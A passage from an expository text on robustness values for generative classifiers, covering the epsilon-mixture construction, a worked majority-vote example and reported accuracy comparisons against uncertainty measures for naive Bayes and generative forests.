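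Their method is for generative classifiers, which estimate a probability p for every combination of a label and a full set of features, and choose the most probable label for the given features. The method surrounds p with a set of distributions that grows with a number δ and contains only p when δ = 0. The robustness value of a prediction is the smallest δ at which some distribution in the set no longer clearly favours the predicted label. This definition closely resembles that of s(x), but the ball is around the model instead of the input.

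One way to build these sets is to mix p with any other distribution q, giving q a weight of ε. Let p₁ be the probability of the applicant's features together with the predicted label, and p₂ their probability together with the runner-up. The most damaging q puts all its probability on her exact features and the runner-up label. The two labels then tie when (1 − ε)p₁ = (1 − ε)p₂ + ε, so the robustness value is

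ε = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 + p₁ − p₂).

In the majority-vote example, suppose all eight inputs are equally common and the model gives the majority label a 90% probability at each. Then p₁ − p₂ is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and the robustness value is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, at every input. The Hamming radius is 2 at two of the inputs and 1 at the others. If one input were ten times rarer and the model still gave its majority label 90%, its robustness value would fall to about 0.01, but its Hamming radius would stay the same. So this robustness value also depends on how common the features are, while s(x) depends only on where the labels change.

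Detavernier and De Bock propose the robustness value as a measure of how far to trust a prediction. They tested it on artificial data with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent once the label is known, trained on 25, 50 or 100 examples. Standard measures of uncertainty became worse at separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones when there were fewer training examples or when the training data differed more from the test data. The robustness value also became worse at this, but by much less. With 100 examples and no difference between training and test data, it was about as good as the standard measures.

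A second study, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), perturbed the parts of a model separately, such as the probability of each feature value for a given label. It measured the size of a perturbation in three ways, giving three robustness values. On 11 datasets, it used each robustness value and each of six uncertainty measures to discard the least trusted predictions, then recorded the accuracy of the rest. For naive Bayes, the best of the three robustness values gave an average accuracy of 82.2% after discarding 10% of predictions and 93.1% after discarding 90%. The best uncertainty measure at each level reached 82.5% and 92.5%.

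The differences were larger for generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one probability distribution. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 90.5% between the same two levels with the robustness value based on total variation distance, but fell from 83.8% to 81.4% with the entropy of the forest's own probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty. An uncertainty measure that compares several retrained forests gave 91.7% accuracy at the second level. The
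 robustness values require no retraining, which is their main practical advantage. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure because the ranking of the measures varied with the model and the share of predictions discarded.

A refused applicant could learn from her robustness value whether slightly different training data might have led to another decision, but not what to change in her application. For every applicant, the mixture that produces the tie adds cases exactly like theirs with the other label, so it doesn't show which features mattered.
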